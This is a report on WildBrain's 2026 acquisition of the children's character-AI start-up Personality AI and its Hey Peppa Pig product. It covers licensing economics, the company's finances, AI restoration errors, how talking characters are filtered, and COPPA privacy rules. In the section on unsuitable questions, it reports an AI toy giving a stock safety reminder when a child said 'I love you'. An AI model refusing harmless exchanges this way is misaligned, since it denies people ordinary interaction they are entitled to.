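# WildBrain's purchase of Personality AI

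## WildBrain and its licensing business before the deal

On 24 August 2026 WildBrain, a family-entertainment company in Toronto that owns Teletubbies and Strawberry Shortcake, bought Personality AI, a start-up that builds talking AI versions of children's characters. John Goscha founded Personality AI in 2025, and the company made Hey Peppa Pig, a voice product that lets children talk with Peppa Pig on Amazon's children's tablets. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that WildBrain paid about US$11 million in cash and one million of its own shares, with further payments to come.

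Personality AI works with generative AI, software that learns patterns from very large amounts of text, speech or pictures and produces new material of the same kind. Character AI is generative AI that converses in the voice and manner of a fictional character. (Character.AI is an unrelated company.) When it announced the purchase, WildBrain (2026) called each talking character a "durable, licensable asset" and presented the start-up as an addition to its licensing business.

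### How a character earns money

Licensing means letting another company, the licensee, use a character for a fee. The fee is usually a royalty, a percentage of sales, and many contracts add a minimum guarantee, which the licensee owes however badly the product sells. The company that holds the rights is the character owner, known in the trade as the "IP owner", for intellectual property. Owners often hire an agency to find licensees and negotiate with them, and the agency keeps a commission on the royalties.

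In an invented example, a shop buys a soft toy from the toy maker for $10 and sells it for $20. The licence sets a royalty of 10% of the wholesale price, so the toy maker owes $1. The agency keeps 30 cents as its 30% commission and passes 70 cents to the character owner. Nearly all of the 70 cents is profit, because the owner did not design, make, ship or stock the toy. The owner can also collect royalties on other products at the same time, such as pyjamas and lunch boxes.

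WildBrain's share of that dollar depends on who owns the character. Its licensing agency, WildBrain CPLG, sells rights to the group's own characters and to those of other owners. The group keeps the whole dollar on a Strawberry Shortcake toy, because it is both owner and agent, and earns the 30 cents when the character belongs to another owner.

Licensing contracts divide the rights by territory and type of product. The Van Gogh Museum (2025) in Amsterdam, for example, appointed WildBrain CPLG as its agent from 1 January 2026 for the whole world except Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The programme focuses on home goods, stationery, gifts and clothing, and can include toys and games but not mobile games. Because rights are divided this finely, even an agency with many clients would need each owner's agreement to sell talking versions of their characters.

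### Years, currencies and EBITDA

WildBrain's financial year runs from 1 July to 30 June and is named after the year it ends in. Its "Q3 2026" is therefore January to March 2026, and the purchase fell in the second month of fiscal 2027. WildBrain reports in Canadian dollars (C$), while the purchase price is in US dollars (US$). In December 2025, one US dollar was worth about C$1.38.

WildBrain's management prefers to measure profit by adjusted EBITDA. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Depreciation and amortization are accounting charges that spread the cost of long-lived assets, such as equipment and programmes, over several years. The adjusted figure also leaves out items of the company's own choosing, including share-based pay, currency gains and losses, reorganization costs and write-downs of programmes. WildBrain (2026) cautions that its figure may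 not be comparable with other companies'. In early 2026, the company reported healthy adjusted EBITDA but still lost money.

### Leaving television

WildBrain got money to spend by giving up two businesses within five months, one of them unwillingly. Until October 2025 it ran four children's channels in Canada: Family Channel, Family Jr., WildBrainTV and Télémagino. Bell, one of the country's biggest cable companies, dropped them earlier that year, and Rogers, another, told WildBrain it would do the same. WildBrain complained to the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, that Rogers was putting it at an undue disadvantage, but the CRTC (2025) sided with Rogers on 31 July 2025. WildBrain then announced that the channels were "no longer commercially viable", as quoted by the trade publication C21Media. A C$40 million deal for the channels business also fell through, according to Thiessen's *WildBrain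 to end channel business*.

The channels earned C$9.3 million before tax on revenue of C$26.4 million in the nine months to March 2025, according to WildBrain's *Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). But they depended on cable companies to carry them, and the two most important ones no longer wanted to. The channels shut on 22 October 2025, and the regulator revoked their licences nine days later.

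The closure freed WildBrain from Canada's ownership rules for broadcasters, though it brought in no windfall. The company replaced its several share classes, which had limited non-Canadians' votes, with a single class.

### Selling Peanuts

The money came from Peanuts, the comic-strip brand of Charlie Brown and Snoopy. In 2017 WildBrain bought 80% of Peanuts and all of Strawberry Shortcake for C$448 million. A year later it sold 39% of Peanuts to Sony for C$236 million. The family of the strip's creator, Charles M. Schulz, held the other 20%. On 18 December 2025 WildBrain agreed to sell its remaining 41% to Sony for C$630 million, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported as US$457 million.

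WildBrain sold its stake in Peanuts because of its debt, even though Peanuts had record revenue in fiscal 2025. WildBrain (2026) reported leverage, a measure of debt against yearly earnings, of 4.88 times at the end of December 2025. When it announced the sale, WildBrain (2025) expected repayment to save about C$50 million a year in interest. It gave up EBITDA of C$27 million a year, or C$43 million counting certain benefits of including Peanuts in the group's accounts. The company calculated that the interest saved was more than double the stake's free cash flow over the previous twelve months. The sale therefore improved WildBrain's cash position but lowered its adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest.

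The sale closed on 2 March 2026. WildBrain received C$618.0 million after preliminary adjustments, and on the same day it repaid all C$550.7 million it owed under its main credit agreement. WildBrain (2026) announced that it had no corporate term debt left. The company was not entirely debt-free, because at the end of March it still owed C$38.8 million in production financing. These short-term loans, secured by programme contracts and tax credits, are ordinary in television production.

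WildBrain had C$112.9 million in cash on 31 March 2026, up from C$68.9 million nine months before. Only part of the cash came from the sale to Sony, which Nick Gawne, the chief financial officer, said brought in about C$48 million after fees and debt repayment.

WildBrain also remains the exclusive licensing agent for Peanuts in Europe, the Middle East, China and much of Asia Pacific, and it still produces new Peanuts programmes and manages the Snoopy channel on YouTube. It recorded C$13.3 million in Peanuts agency commissions for the nine months to March 2026, up from C$11.7 million a year earlier. If the invented toy were a Snoopy sold in one of those territories, the sale of WildBrain's Peanuts stake would have reduced its economic share of the dollar from about 59 cents (the agent's 30 cents plus 41% of the owner's 70) to 30.

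### The company that remained

WildBrain's reported revenue fell by far more than its 41% stake in Peanuts would suggest, because it had controlled the brand and counted all of the brand's revenue as its own, subtracting the other owners' share of the profit further down in the accounts. For July to September 2025, WildBrain originally reported revenue of C$125.5 million, including C$81.1 million from licensing. Without Peanuts and the television channels, revenue for the same quarter is C$57.9 million. WildBrain's fiscal 2026 forecast of C$560 million to C$590 million in revenue, which included television, no longer applied, and management suspended its guidance in December.

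The table compares WildBrain's results for the quarter to March 2026, published on 13 May, with those for the same quarter a year earlier. "Continuing operations" are the businesses WildBrain still has, so their figures exclude the channels and Peanuts in both years to make the comparison fair.

| C$ million, continuing operations | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 72.9 | 61.2 |
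| of which licensing | 18.7 | 25.1 |
| of which programmes and channels | 54.2 | 36.1 |
| Gross margin (revenue less direct production costs) | 23.8 | 28.0 |
| Adjusted EBITDA, shareholders' part | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Net loss, shareholders' part | 18.6 | 19.9 |

Revenue fell by 16% while licensing revenue rose by 35%. Management attributed most of the fall to timing, because WildBrain had been producing *Finding Her Edge*, a live-action figure-skating series for Netflix, the year before and had nothing of that size in production in early 2026. Netflix has ordered a second season, which gives the explanation some support. Revenue from the digital channels also fell. Gawne attributed this to changes in the mix of partners, which may be harder to reverse.

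WildBrain's licensing revenue had also grown in the previous quarter, by 24% to C$27.3 million. Licensing now made up 41% of revenue, up from 26% a year earlier, and because it costs little to deliver, gross margin rose even though total revenue fell. In December, chief executive Josh Scherba had said that Strawberry Shortcake grew nearly 200% in a year and Teletubbies more than 60%. He didn't give dollar amounts, so if the brands were small, this growth may have made little difference to the company's results.

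How does a company with adjusted EBITDA of C$5.8 million lose C$19.9 million? Finance costs took C$21.5 million and reorganization and related costs C$6.4 million, while amortization, share-based pay and currency losses took another C$6.3 million between them. A tax credit of C$8.5 million gave some of it back. Nearly all of the finance costs belonged to debt that WildBrain repaid during the quarter, and most of the reorganization bill was for retention bonuses and restructuring around the Peanuts sale. Without those two items the company would have come within about C$0.5 million of breaking even before tax. (Gawne gave the quarter's net loss as C$14 million when he spoke to analysts, but the results release and the accounts both have C$19.9 million.)

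WildBrain went into the summer with cash, little debt and a business that was close to breaking even. Investors did not value it highly. Stockwatch, a market-data site that carried the August announcement by WildBrain (2026), listed the shares at C$1.47 at the close on the day of the purchase and the company's market value at about C$311 million, roughly half of what Sony had paid for the Peanuts stake.

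### Three divisions and a technology budget

On 8 May 2026 WildBrain (2026) set out the company's three divisions under new names and mostly new job titles:

- Franchise and Global Licensing contains the brands that WildBrain owns, among them Strawberry Shortcake, Teletubbies, *Yo Gabba Gabba!*, *In the Night Garden*, *Inspector Gadget* and *Degrassi*, as well as WildBrain CPLG. Ben Peace runs the brands and Maarten Weck the agency.
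- Content, under Stephanie Betts, develops and makes programmes, both animated and live-action.
- WildBrain Network, under Kate Smith, sells advertising on more than 1,000 channels on YouTube and free streaming services. Viewers watch over 17 billion minutes a month on them.

The agency was adding clients at the time. It had just expanded its work for Dr. Seuss Enterprises, and Sega and Rovio had appointed it to license Angry Birds in Europe, the Middle East and Korea. If WildBrain began selling talking characters to other owners, it would approach these clients first.

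In December 2025, WildBrain said the Peanuts sale would allow it to invest roughly C$50 million to C$100 million in growth. Its priorities included "emerging technologies" and "disciplined bolt-on acquisitions", meaning small purchases that add to an existing business. By March 2026, its technology priority had narrowed to automation and operating efficiency.

The fullest account is in the transcript of WildBrain's *Fiscal 2026 Q3 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held on 14 May. Gawne told analysts that the company had started six technology projects and was considering more. The projects were meant to lower overheads by modernizing the finance systems, improving the company's data and automating routine work. He expected benefits in calendar 2027 but no big effect until fiscal 2028. As he described them, these were back-office projects rather than products for children.

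During questions, RBC analyst Drew McReynolds asked how the company would balance buying back its own shares against investing in the business. Gawne answered that it could afford both and was also looking at acquisitions, which was the closest thing to a hint of the August purchase. The company had bought back only a little over 600,000 shares by that date. The first 358,600 had cost C$542,310, so most of the new capacity was still unspent.

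### The Super Mario restorations

Earlier in the year of the deal, WildBrain had tried AI on one of its old shows, and the result embarrassed the company. The project was a set of AI-assisted restorations of *The Super Mario Bros. Super Show!*, a 1989 children's series, part live action and part cartoon, that WildBrain distributes. When the animation news site Cartoon Brew reported the purchase of Personality AI, it contrasted the deal with this "much less successful experiment".

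The method was upscaling. Old television pictures have too little detail for modern screens, so the software enlarges them and estimates the missing detail. The estimates are often good for clean images, but if an image is blurred or badly drawn, the software may add things that weren't in the original.

Kotaku (2026) reported that MeTV Toons, an American channel for classic cartoons, began showing the episodes on 30 March 2026, just as a new Mario film was reaching cinemas. Viewers were posting screenshots by the next day. Cartoon Brew found smeared characters, inconsistent linework and faces with drifting proportions. The software had also changed the lettering of the opening title to "The Suele Mario Bros. Super Show". Fans who compared the broadcast with the untouched episodes on YouTube, some of them on WildBrain's own Mario channel, preferred the old ones despite their low-budget animation.

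Kotaku attributed the alterations to MeTV, but WildBrain explained them in a statement to Cartoon Brew, describing the process as "human-led, AI-assisted". The company said its studio had not done the work and that the people who manage its library of older shows had overseen it. It reported "very positive results" overall and blamed the distortions on the age of the material, which did not always contain enough information for the AI tools to interpret. It was reviewing the episodes and correcting errors. The press material for the broadcast had not mentioned AI.

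The reception was plainly bad, though the evidence for it is thin in places. It consists of screenshots, fans' posts and articles that rely on one another. Engadget's *The Super Mario Bros. cartoon is back, but looks really weird*, for example, drew on Kotaku's report. WildBrain did not say how many episodes were affected. Other companies got the same result. Gizmodo's *Corporate Hacks Have Turned ‘Roseanne’ and ‘A Different World’ Into AI-Upscaled Nightmares* described melting faces and illegible background text in old sitcoms on Peacock and Netflix.

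WildBrain says professionals oversaw the AI restorations, but a misspelt title in the opening sequence still went to air. The error is some evidence about how well WildBrain checks AI output, but poor evidence about how well Personality AI's products work, because restoring pictures and holding a conversation are different uses of AI. Anyone could have watched the finished recording before it aired. A talking character makes up its replies while the child waits, so the checks have to work without anyone seeing the reply first.

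## Personality AI and its talking Peppa Pig

John Goscha had founded at least four companies before he started Personality AI in 2025, including IdeaPaint, which makes a paint that turns walls into whiteboards, and Lucidity, which worked on lighting. His companies had raised more than US$100 million, according to VentureBeat's short biography *John Goscha, Native Voice*. The biography predates Personality AI, so that figure doesn't include the start-up's funding.

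Native Voice, which Goscha founded in 2020, came closest to his present work. A voice assistant starts listening when someone says its wake word, such as "Alexa" for Amazon's assistant. Each big assistant had its own platform, and switching between them was inconvenient, according to Startup Savant's *Shaping the Future of Voice Technology*. Users often reached a smaller brand's assistant through an app or one of the big assistants. Native Voice's software let several assistants share one device, each with its own wake word, according to *John Goscha CEO of Native Voice on Simultaneous Access* (2022), an episode of the Voicebot podcast. audioXpress reported that the headphone maker Skullcandy would add the software to two lines of wireless earbuds through an update in 2022.

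Native Voice announced that partnership at Alexa Live, an Amazon event, so Goscha had dealings with Amazon's voice business about three years before Amazon picked his new start-up. WildBrain did not say what happened to Native Voice.

Amazon Kids+ is Amazon's subscription service of ad-free material for children. Amazon introduced the service's first conversational product, Explore with Alexa, in 2023. Two years later it selected Personality AI to build a generative AI platform for Kids+, according to WildBrain. "Platform" suggests software that could support many characters, but Hey Peppa Pig is the only product WildBrain named, and Cartoon Brew called it the start-up's biggest project so far. WildBrain gave no terms for the Amazon contract. If Amazon has rights in the platform, WildBrain may not be free to offer the same software to other customers.

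Thiessen reported in *WildBrain acquires tech developer Personality AI in $11M U.S. deal* that Personality AI has its headquarters in Los Angeles. WildBrain described the staff as AI engineers, child development experts and entertainment producers, but its announcement gave no headcount, revenue or investor names, and neither did the trade reports. The announcement used the plural "vendors" for the sellers, so Goscha was probably not the only owner.

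### Hey Peppa Pig

Peppa Pig is the four-year-old main character of a British cartoon for preschool children. The American toy company Hasbro owns her, so the start-up's best-known product features a character that WildBrain has no share in. Hey Peppa Pig came out in December 2025 on Amazon's Fire Kids tablets, and in August 2026 WildBrain still listed no other device for it.

A child talks with Peppa through games and activities based on the television series. WildBrain did not describe any of the games, but it published pictures of a landing screen and a gameplay screen, so the product makes some use of the tablet's display. The product's name is phrased like a wake phrase, which Native Voice worked with, but it is unclear whether a child has to say it to make Peppa respond.

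Hasbro has also released a simpler talking Peppa, offering families birthday greetings and similar videos in an AI-made voice (*Peppa Pig Joins Cameo Kids to Deliver Personalized Video Messages*). Unlike those one-way messages, Hey Peppa Pig lets the child answer back and change the subject, which makes it much harder to control what Peppa says.

WildBrain's announcement mentions time limits but not how long they are, who sets them or what happens when time runs out. It also does not list languages, countries or parental controls. However, *Amazon Debuts New PEPPA PIG Fire Tablet for Kids* (Cap, 2025) described a Peppa-themed tablet for the United States with a year of Kids+, parental controls and time limits for the device. A parent could use these to cut off the tablet after half an hour, for example, but that is different from a limit on talking to Peppa. The American tablet is also weak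 evidence about where Hey Peppa Pig is available.

Independent reviews are hard to find, so it is difficult to say whether children enjoy the product, how often Peppa misunderstands them, or how long they keep using it. Cartoon Brew and Thiessen both relied on WildBrain's description, and neither reported trying the product.

### How a character AI answers a question

WildBrain has described the product only in general terms, but most spoken character AIs use a chain of separate programs that each do one job. Some newer systems use a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. They respond faster but are harder to supervise because there may be no intermediate text for another program to check.

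If a four-year-old asks Peppa why worms come out when it rains, the tablet's microphone picks up the sound, and software has to detect when the child has finished speaking. Small children often pause mid-sentence, so the software can easily get this wrong. The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells* reported on a Cambridge University study in which parents said the toy Gabbo talked over children and didn't detect when they interrupted.

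Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text by estimating which words most probably produced the sounds. Most of this software is trained mainly on adult speech, so a child who says "wowms" and "wains" is harder to transcribe, although the rest of the sentence helps identify the words.

Next, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scores the question for things such as violence, self-harm, physical danger and personal details. The question about worms passes this check, so it goes on to a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it to the text.

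Without further instructions, the model would probably produce a small lecture on soil and oxygen. The system therefore sends it other text along with the question:

- A character description, which might state that Peppa is four, lives with Mummy Pig, Daddy Pig and her brother George, loves muddy puddles and uses short sentences.
- Passages from a knowledge base, a collection of approved text. Software searches the collection for material about worms and adds the best matches.
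- The conversation so far, so that the child can ask "but why?" and get a sensible answer.

The model might then write that worms can wriggle more easily when the ground is wet, and ask whether the child likes puddles too. The description and the knowledge base guide the model's answers, but it still has what it learned in training, so a child can bring up a topic that nobody prepared for and get an answer. A stricter design would limit the model to choosing from lines that people wrote in advance, which is safer but makes the conversation duller.

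Another program checks the reply before the child hears it. It looks for unsuitable content and can also enforce the owner's rules, for example that Peppa never mentions a rival cartoon. Haivivi's *Is My Child Safe Talking to an AI?*, a Chinese toy maker's account of its BubblePal device, describes three layers of filters that block frightening or harmful replies at this point. If the reply passes, speech synthesis software reads it aloud in Peppa's voice, usually after learning the voice from an actor's recordings. (Actors' terms are a sore point for Peppa in particular, as Euronews' *Peppa Pig controversy as Hasbro introduce AI clause for child actors* (2026) reported.)

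All of this has to happen quickly, before the child asks again or walks off. Many systems save time by speaking the first sentence while the model is still generating the second. The output check then has to run on each sentence before the reply is complete.

### When the question is unsuitable

If the child asks whether she can drink the blue stuff under the sink, the input check should spot the danger and keep the question from reaching the language model. The system instead plays a prewritten reply telling her no, because it could make her very poorly, and to go and tell a grown-up now. The reply should still sound like Peppa, but it can't be so playful that the child misses the warning.

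The system can fail even if both checks work as intended. If a child mumbles, for example, the speech recognition software might transcribe only "can I drink the blue stuff", which the input check would pass. The language model could then reply that blue drinks are yummy, and the output check would pass that too because the remark looks harmless. Designers can reduce the risk by making the character ask again when the transcription is doubtful. They can also make it answer every question about whether to eat or drink something with "ask a grown-up first".

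Checks can also be too strict. In the Cambridge study, a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", and the toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The Week did not explain the cause, but the reply reads like a stock safety message triggered at the wrong time.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Suppose children have a million exchanges a day with a character, and the language model writes an unsuitable reply once in every thousand. An output check that catches 95% of those 1,000 replies lets 50 through. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the good replies, it blocks 9,990 of them, more than ten for every bad reply it stops. A stricter setting would let fewer bad replies through but block more good ones. Adding a second check helps if it catches what the first one misses, but two checks based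 on similar models tend to miss the same things.

### What WildBrain has disclosed

WildBrain's announcement has a phrase for nearly every part of this chain, but few details.

| Part of the system | WildBrain's description | Details it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | A voice product that stores no recordings | Whose software it uses, how well it understands small children, and whether their speech leaves the tablet |
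| Checks on questions and replies | "moderated interactions" and "layered quality control" | The number of checks, their error rates and the part people play in them |
| Language model | "proprietary generative AI" and "custom model builds" | The underlying model and its maker |
| Knowledge base | "age-appropriate knowledge bases" | Their contents and the ages they suit |
| Synthetic voice | Work with character owners and "voice talent" | Who recorded Peppa's voice, and on what terms |

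"Proprietary" probably means that Personality AI adapted another company's large language model and wrote its own software around it. Training a model from scratch takes a great deal of money and computing power, and Personality AI went from its founding to a finished product in a year at most. Building on outside models is normal, and Haivivi openly advertises that BubblePal uses several. But the supplier could change or withdraw the model, and Personality AI would then have to test its characters again.

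"Moderated" is also vague. It could mean that software moderates the conversations, and people only write the rules in advance or read samples afterwards.

The rest of the company's safety list concerns how children use the product, including the time limits, advice from child development experts, "enriching experiences" and a design that encourages "interaction but not co-dependence". The company also promises not to store or make money from children's personal data, and it belongs to a privacy certification program run by PRIVO. Parents could check the time limits themselves, but dependence is much harder to judge, and WildBrain did not say how the company measures it.

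That goal is in some tension with WildBrain's promise to investors, in the same announcement, of an "always-on experience" and "more continuous interaction between fans and brands". The two can be compatible if "always-on" means only that Peppa is available between new episodes. But a business that earns more when children talk more has a reason to set generous time limits, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more without knowing the actual limits.

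The promise about recordings has a drawback for parents too. If the company keeps no record of a conversation, it can't show a mother what her daughter asked Peppa yesterday, and it has less material for finding its own mistakes. The wording covers voice recordings and information that identifies a user, so it may allow anonymous transcripts.

Companies that make talking products for children are often this vague. Fairplay (2025), an American children's advocacy group, complained in an open letter that makers of AI toys tell parents too little about their models, testing, guardrails and data handling. Most of the complaint would also apply to WildBrain's announcement, although Hey Peppa Pig is a tablet product rather than a toy.

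### One build for many products

Personality AI sells what it calls "single-instance custom AIs", by which it seems to mean one master version of each character. The company says it creates "a single, fully licensed AI" that can go into toys, apps, kiosks and other products, and its slogan is "One Build, Endless Opportunities". In computing, an instance usually means one running copy of a program, but a popular character would need many copies to talk with thousands of children at once.

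Under ordinary licensing, a toy maker, a game studio and a theme park might each hire a different supplier to make a talking Peppa. Hasbro would have to approve all three versions, which might give different names for Peppa's teacher. With a master version, the owner approves the character once and each licensee connects its product to that version. Both corrections and new mistakes in the master then reach every product.

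Other companies sell much the same service. UG Labs' *For Studios & Licensors* describes a process in which the character's owner supplies voice samples, style guides and a "character bible", the reference document writers use to keep a character consistent. UG Labs clones the voice and builds the AI, and the owner tests it, asks for changes and approves it. UG Labs then tracks the number and length of sessions so that the owner can calculate royalties. It advertises that the whole job takes days. If that is true, building a character is not a large barrier to competitors, and Personality AI's advantage would have to come from its safety record, its contacts or its price. Axios' *Hasbro to license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head, other characters* (2026) reported that Hasbro is also working with the voice company ElevenLabs on a separate set of characters.

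The character description, the owner's rules, much of the knowledge base and the list of test questions could carry over from one product to the next. Other parts depend on where the child is and what she is holding.

A soft toy has no screen, so any game that asks the child to tap a picture needs a spoken replacement. The toy also needs a microphone that works under a blanket, a way for parents to set it up, and something for Peppa to say when the internet connection drops. A shop kiosk has a screen, but the shop is noisy, several children may shout at once, and no parent has set up an account for them. Its conversations would also have to be short because of the queue. A phone app is closest to the existing product, though it would lose any of the Fire tablet's parental controls that Hey Peppa Pig relies on.

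Adding a language takes more work than adding a device. The company would need speech recognition that understands small children in that language, a new voice, and new filters, because a filter that catches English slang may miss the Spanish equivalent. Replies also need to suit the child's age. Common Sense Media, an American organization that reviews media and technology for families, found that AI toys often gave replies too complex for young children. A Peppa for three-year-olds and an Inspector Gadget for nine-year-olds would need different vocabulary, topics and answers to the same awkward question.

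Rights also do not carry over automatically between territories or types of product, so one AI may need a separate contract for each, including the actor's consent to each use of the voice.

Unlike the soft toy on which the character's owner collects a $1 royalty, a character AI also costs money to run, because every reply uses computing power. If an exchange cost a tenth of a cent (another invented figure), a child who had 50 a day would cost US$1.50 a month for as long as she kept talking. A toy maker that sells the toy once can't cover that forever, so somebody has to pay a subscription or other continuing fee. Kids+ already charges a subscription, which makes it a convenient place to launch the product. WildBrain's management believes Personality AI can earn recurring revenue at attractive margins, but it did not say whether Amazon, Hasbro or both pay for Peppa, or how much her conversations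 cost.

By the time of the sale, Personality AI had not publicly shown that one build works across several products. WildBrain referred to a growing pipeline of "prospective" licensing engagements but named no toy or kiosk. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon had begun removing AI toys for children and was introducing tough safety checks for new ones. Amazon, Personality AI's first big customer, could therefore offer its Peppa on a tablet but refuse to sell a toy version.

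## Children's privacy law and what the certificate covers

WildBrain's main outside evidence that Personality AI's products are safe is their certification by PRIVO, an American company that checks whether online services comply with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. The law covers commercial online services that are aimed at children under 13 or that know they are collecting personal information from them. It clearly covers a talking Peppa Pig, because the use of animated characters is one sign that a service is aimed at children.

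### Recording a child's voice

The current regulation, the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), sets out the detailed duties. A recording of a child's voice has counted as personal information since 2013. An IP address or a device's serial number also counts if it can be used to recognize a user over time and across different services.

Before a company collects any of this, it normally has to notify the parent and get "verifiable parental consent". The consent method, such as a card payment, a signed form or a video call with trained staff, must give reasonable assurance that the person agreeing is the parent. Parents can later see what the company collected, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The company also can't require a child to give more information to play a game than the game reasonably needs, even if the parent agrees.

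Several companies asked the FTC whether these rules required consent if they turned a child's speech into text and deleted the recording at once. In 2017 the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* said that a company has collected a recording even if it deletes it immediately. But the agency accepted that children who can't yet write may need to speak, and it saw little risk in a recording that is deleted immediately, so it promised not to take action over missing consent in such cases.

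The 2025 rule made that promise a formal exception. A company does not need consent if it collects a recording "and no other personal information", uses it only to respond to the child's specific request, does not disclose it, and deletes it immediately afterwards. It must still explain in an online notice how it uses recordings and that it deletes them.

The exception fits a search better than a conversation. When a child asks Peppa about worms, the recording is used to meet the child's request. But Peppa may also ask for the child's name, and the FTC's 2017 policy excludes companies that request personal information by voice. An online product also normally receives the tablet's IP address. The rule has a separate exception for identifiers used only to run a service, but it too is worded for companies that collect nothing else, so it is unclear whether a company can rely on both.

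Parental consent would avoid these difficulties. Amazon may already obtain it when a parent sets up Kids+, but WildBrain did not say whether Hey Peppa Pig relies on consent or on the exception.

### What changed in 2025

The FTC published its amendments on 22 April 2025, and they took effect on 23 June. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. Hey Peppa Pig came out during the transition, and WildBrain bought its maker four months after the deadline.

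The amendments added biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, to the definition of personal information. A voiceprint is a numerical description of a voice that software can use to recognize the speaker. Peppa would need something like a voiceprint to tell a girl from her brother by sound alone. Industry groups wanted the definition to cover only identifiers that a company uses to recognize people, but the FTC included any that "can be used" that way. It also refused a general exception for biometric data that a company deletes promptly, but it dropped a proposal to cover all "data derived from voice data", which commenters had criticized as too broad.

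Parents also gained more control over AI training. A company now needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC specified that disclosure to train or develop AI is never integral, so a parent can let a child talk to a character without letting another company train its models on the conversation. A company that trains its own model on children's data doesn't need the separate consent, but it still has to tell parents and get their ordinary consent, and it can't train on recordings collected under the audio exception.

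The old rule limited how long companies could keep children's data, but some could read it as allowing them to keep the data forever. The new rule bans indefinite retention. Each company must have a written policy that states why it collects the data, its business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it, and must include the policy in its online notice.

The notice must also name the third parties that receive children's information, but the definition of "third party" excludes suppliers that only help run the service and don't use the information for anything else. A company that supplies Peppa's speech recognition or language model could fall into that group, and parents might then never learn its name. Personality AI would still need written assurance that the supplier protects the data.

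### How PRIVO checks its members

COPPA lets private organizations run certification schemes, called Safe Harbor programs, if the FTC approves their rules. PRIVO has run one since 2004. WildBrain calls the program "FTC-approved", which means that the agency approved PRIVO's program, not Personality AI or its products. A company that follows the program's rules is deemed to comply with most of the COPPA rule. The FTC can still investigate the company, but takes its record in the program into account. PRIVO's *What is a COPPA Safe Harbor and why work with one* says that membership is not a "free pass".

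The companies that PRIVO inspects pay it fees, which are confidential. Flick (2013), in *Request for Confidential Treatment*, asked the FTC on PRIVO's behalf to withhold the membership agreement from the public because it dealt largely with PRIVO's compensation. The guidelines filed with that letter are public and describe the inspections, but details may have changed because Safe Harbor programs had to submit revised guidelines by October 2025.

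Under the 2013 guidelines, a company fills in a form about its data practices and attests that the answers are accurate. PRIVO then reviews the form, the privacy policy and the service, and lists what needs fixing. After certification, the member reports changes every quarter and completes a full self-evaluation every year. PRIVO monitors the service at least annually, makes unannounced checks, and can ask to interview technical staff or inspect the company's premises.

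If PRIVO finds a violation, it tells the member what to correct. A member that doesn't can lose its certificate, and PRIVO refers serious cases to the FTC if the member hasn't fixed the problem after a warning. Parents can also complain to PRIVO directly.

PRIVO's current *COPPA Safe Harbor Program* describes a similar routine. It includes an audit of the product, its privacy notices and its contracts with other companies, as well as scans for tracking software and a yearly audit. A scan can show that a tablet app sends data to a server, but not how long the server keeps it. For that, PRIVO has to rely on documents and the company's statements unless it inspects the server itself. Other Safe Harbor programs doubted that they could do this kind of work. When the FTC proposed that they review members' security as well as their privacy practices, kidSAFE objected that this exceeded its competence.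 The FTC adopted the requirement anyway.

The same PRIVO page offers consulting and staff training, and promises to help brands "find new ways to increase engagement and sales". One commenter told the FTC that advising companies while overseeing them is a conflict of interest, and another pointed out that every program has a reason to want more members. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which rates video games and runs its own Safe Harbor program, replied that the FTC's supervision was robust. The FTC added no specific rule on conflicts, but programs must now tell it each year about their business model and any extra services. They must also send it the complaints they receive about members breaking program rules.

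Programs must also publish a list of their members and each certified website or service. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Safe Harbors Work for Children's Online Privacy Protection*, a defence of the system by two PRIVO executives, noted that PRIVO already listed services individually. This matters for a business that reuses its characters, because a certificate for Hey Peppa Pig on a tablet would not automatically cover a talking Teletubby toy, even if both used the same software. In its announcement, WildBrain calls Personality AI "part of" the program and says its products go through certification, but does not list the certified products.

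The inspection results stay private. The FTC decided against making programs publish them, partly because they may contain trade secrets and partly because publicity could discourage inspectors from recording problems. A parent can therefore check whether PRIVO certified a service but can't read what the inspection found.

### "On devices or remotely"

WildBrain said that Personality AI does not store voice recordings or any other "Personally Identifiable Information" about users, "on devices or remotely". The claim covers less than it seems to, but there is some reason to believe it. The audio exception requires immediate deletion, PRIVO has the right to check, and the FTC can punish a company for deceiving consumers about privacy.

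The claim is about storage, so it would still be true if every word a child said were sent to a server, as long as the server deleted the recording after use. The product probably works this way, because large language models and good speech recognition usually run in data centres. Encryption can protect the recording in transit, but the server normally has to decrypt it to process it. The FTC's view is that a company has collected a recording even if it keeps it for only a second.

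Transcripts are the largest gap. Curio, which makes AI toys, keeps no raw audio either, but it automatically stores the text of children's conversations for 90 days and lets parents view and delete it. Personality AI could do the same without breaking its promise, as long as the text identified nobody. But a child may mention her full name, school or street. Under COPPA, even a remark that identifies nobody by itself, such as one about worms, can become personal information if the company collects it from the child and combines it with an identifier such as the tablet's serial number.

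"Personally Identifiable Information" is also a looser term than COPPA's "personal information". Some companies use it only for details such as names and addresses. The announcement did not define the term, and if WildBrain used it that way, Personality AI could be keeping server logs with IP addresses.

If Personality AI stores nothing about a child, the Peppa character can't use on Tuesday what the child said on Monday, unless another company keeps the information or Personality AI has found a way to keep it without identifying the child. A daily time limit also requires a stored count of the minutes used, which the tablet or the child's Amazon profile could keep.

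The sentence covers only Personality AI, but Amazon runs both the tablet and the subscription. Amazon's *Children's Privacy Disclosure* says that if a parent hasn't given permission to collect a child's information, Amazon may process the child's voice for certain services but won't store the recordings. If a parent has given permission, Amazon keeps the child's information for as long as its stated purposes require. Amazon keeps recordings from its children's version of Alexa to let parents listen to them and to improve its services. Conversations with Peppa may fall under different rules, so this doesn't prove that Amazon keeps them, but WildBrain's statement doesn't rule it out.

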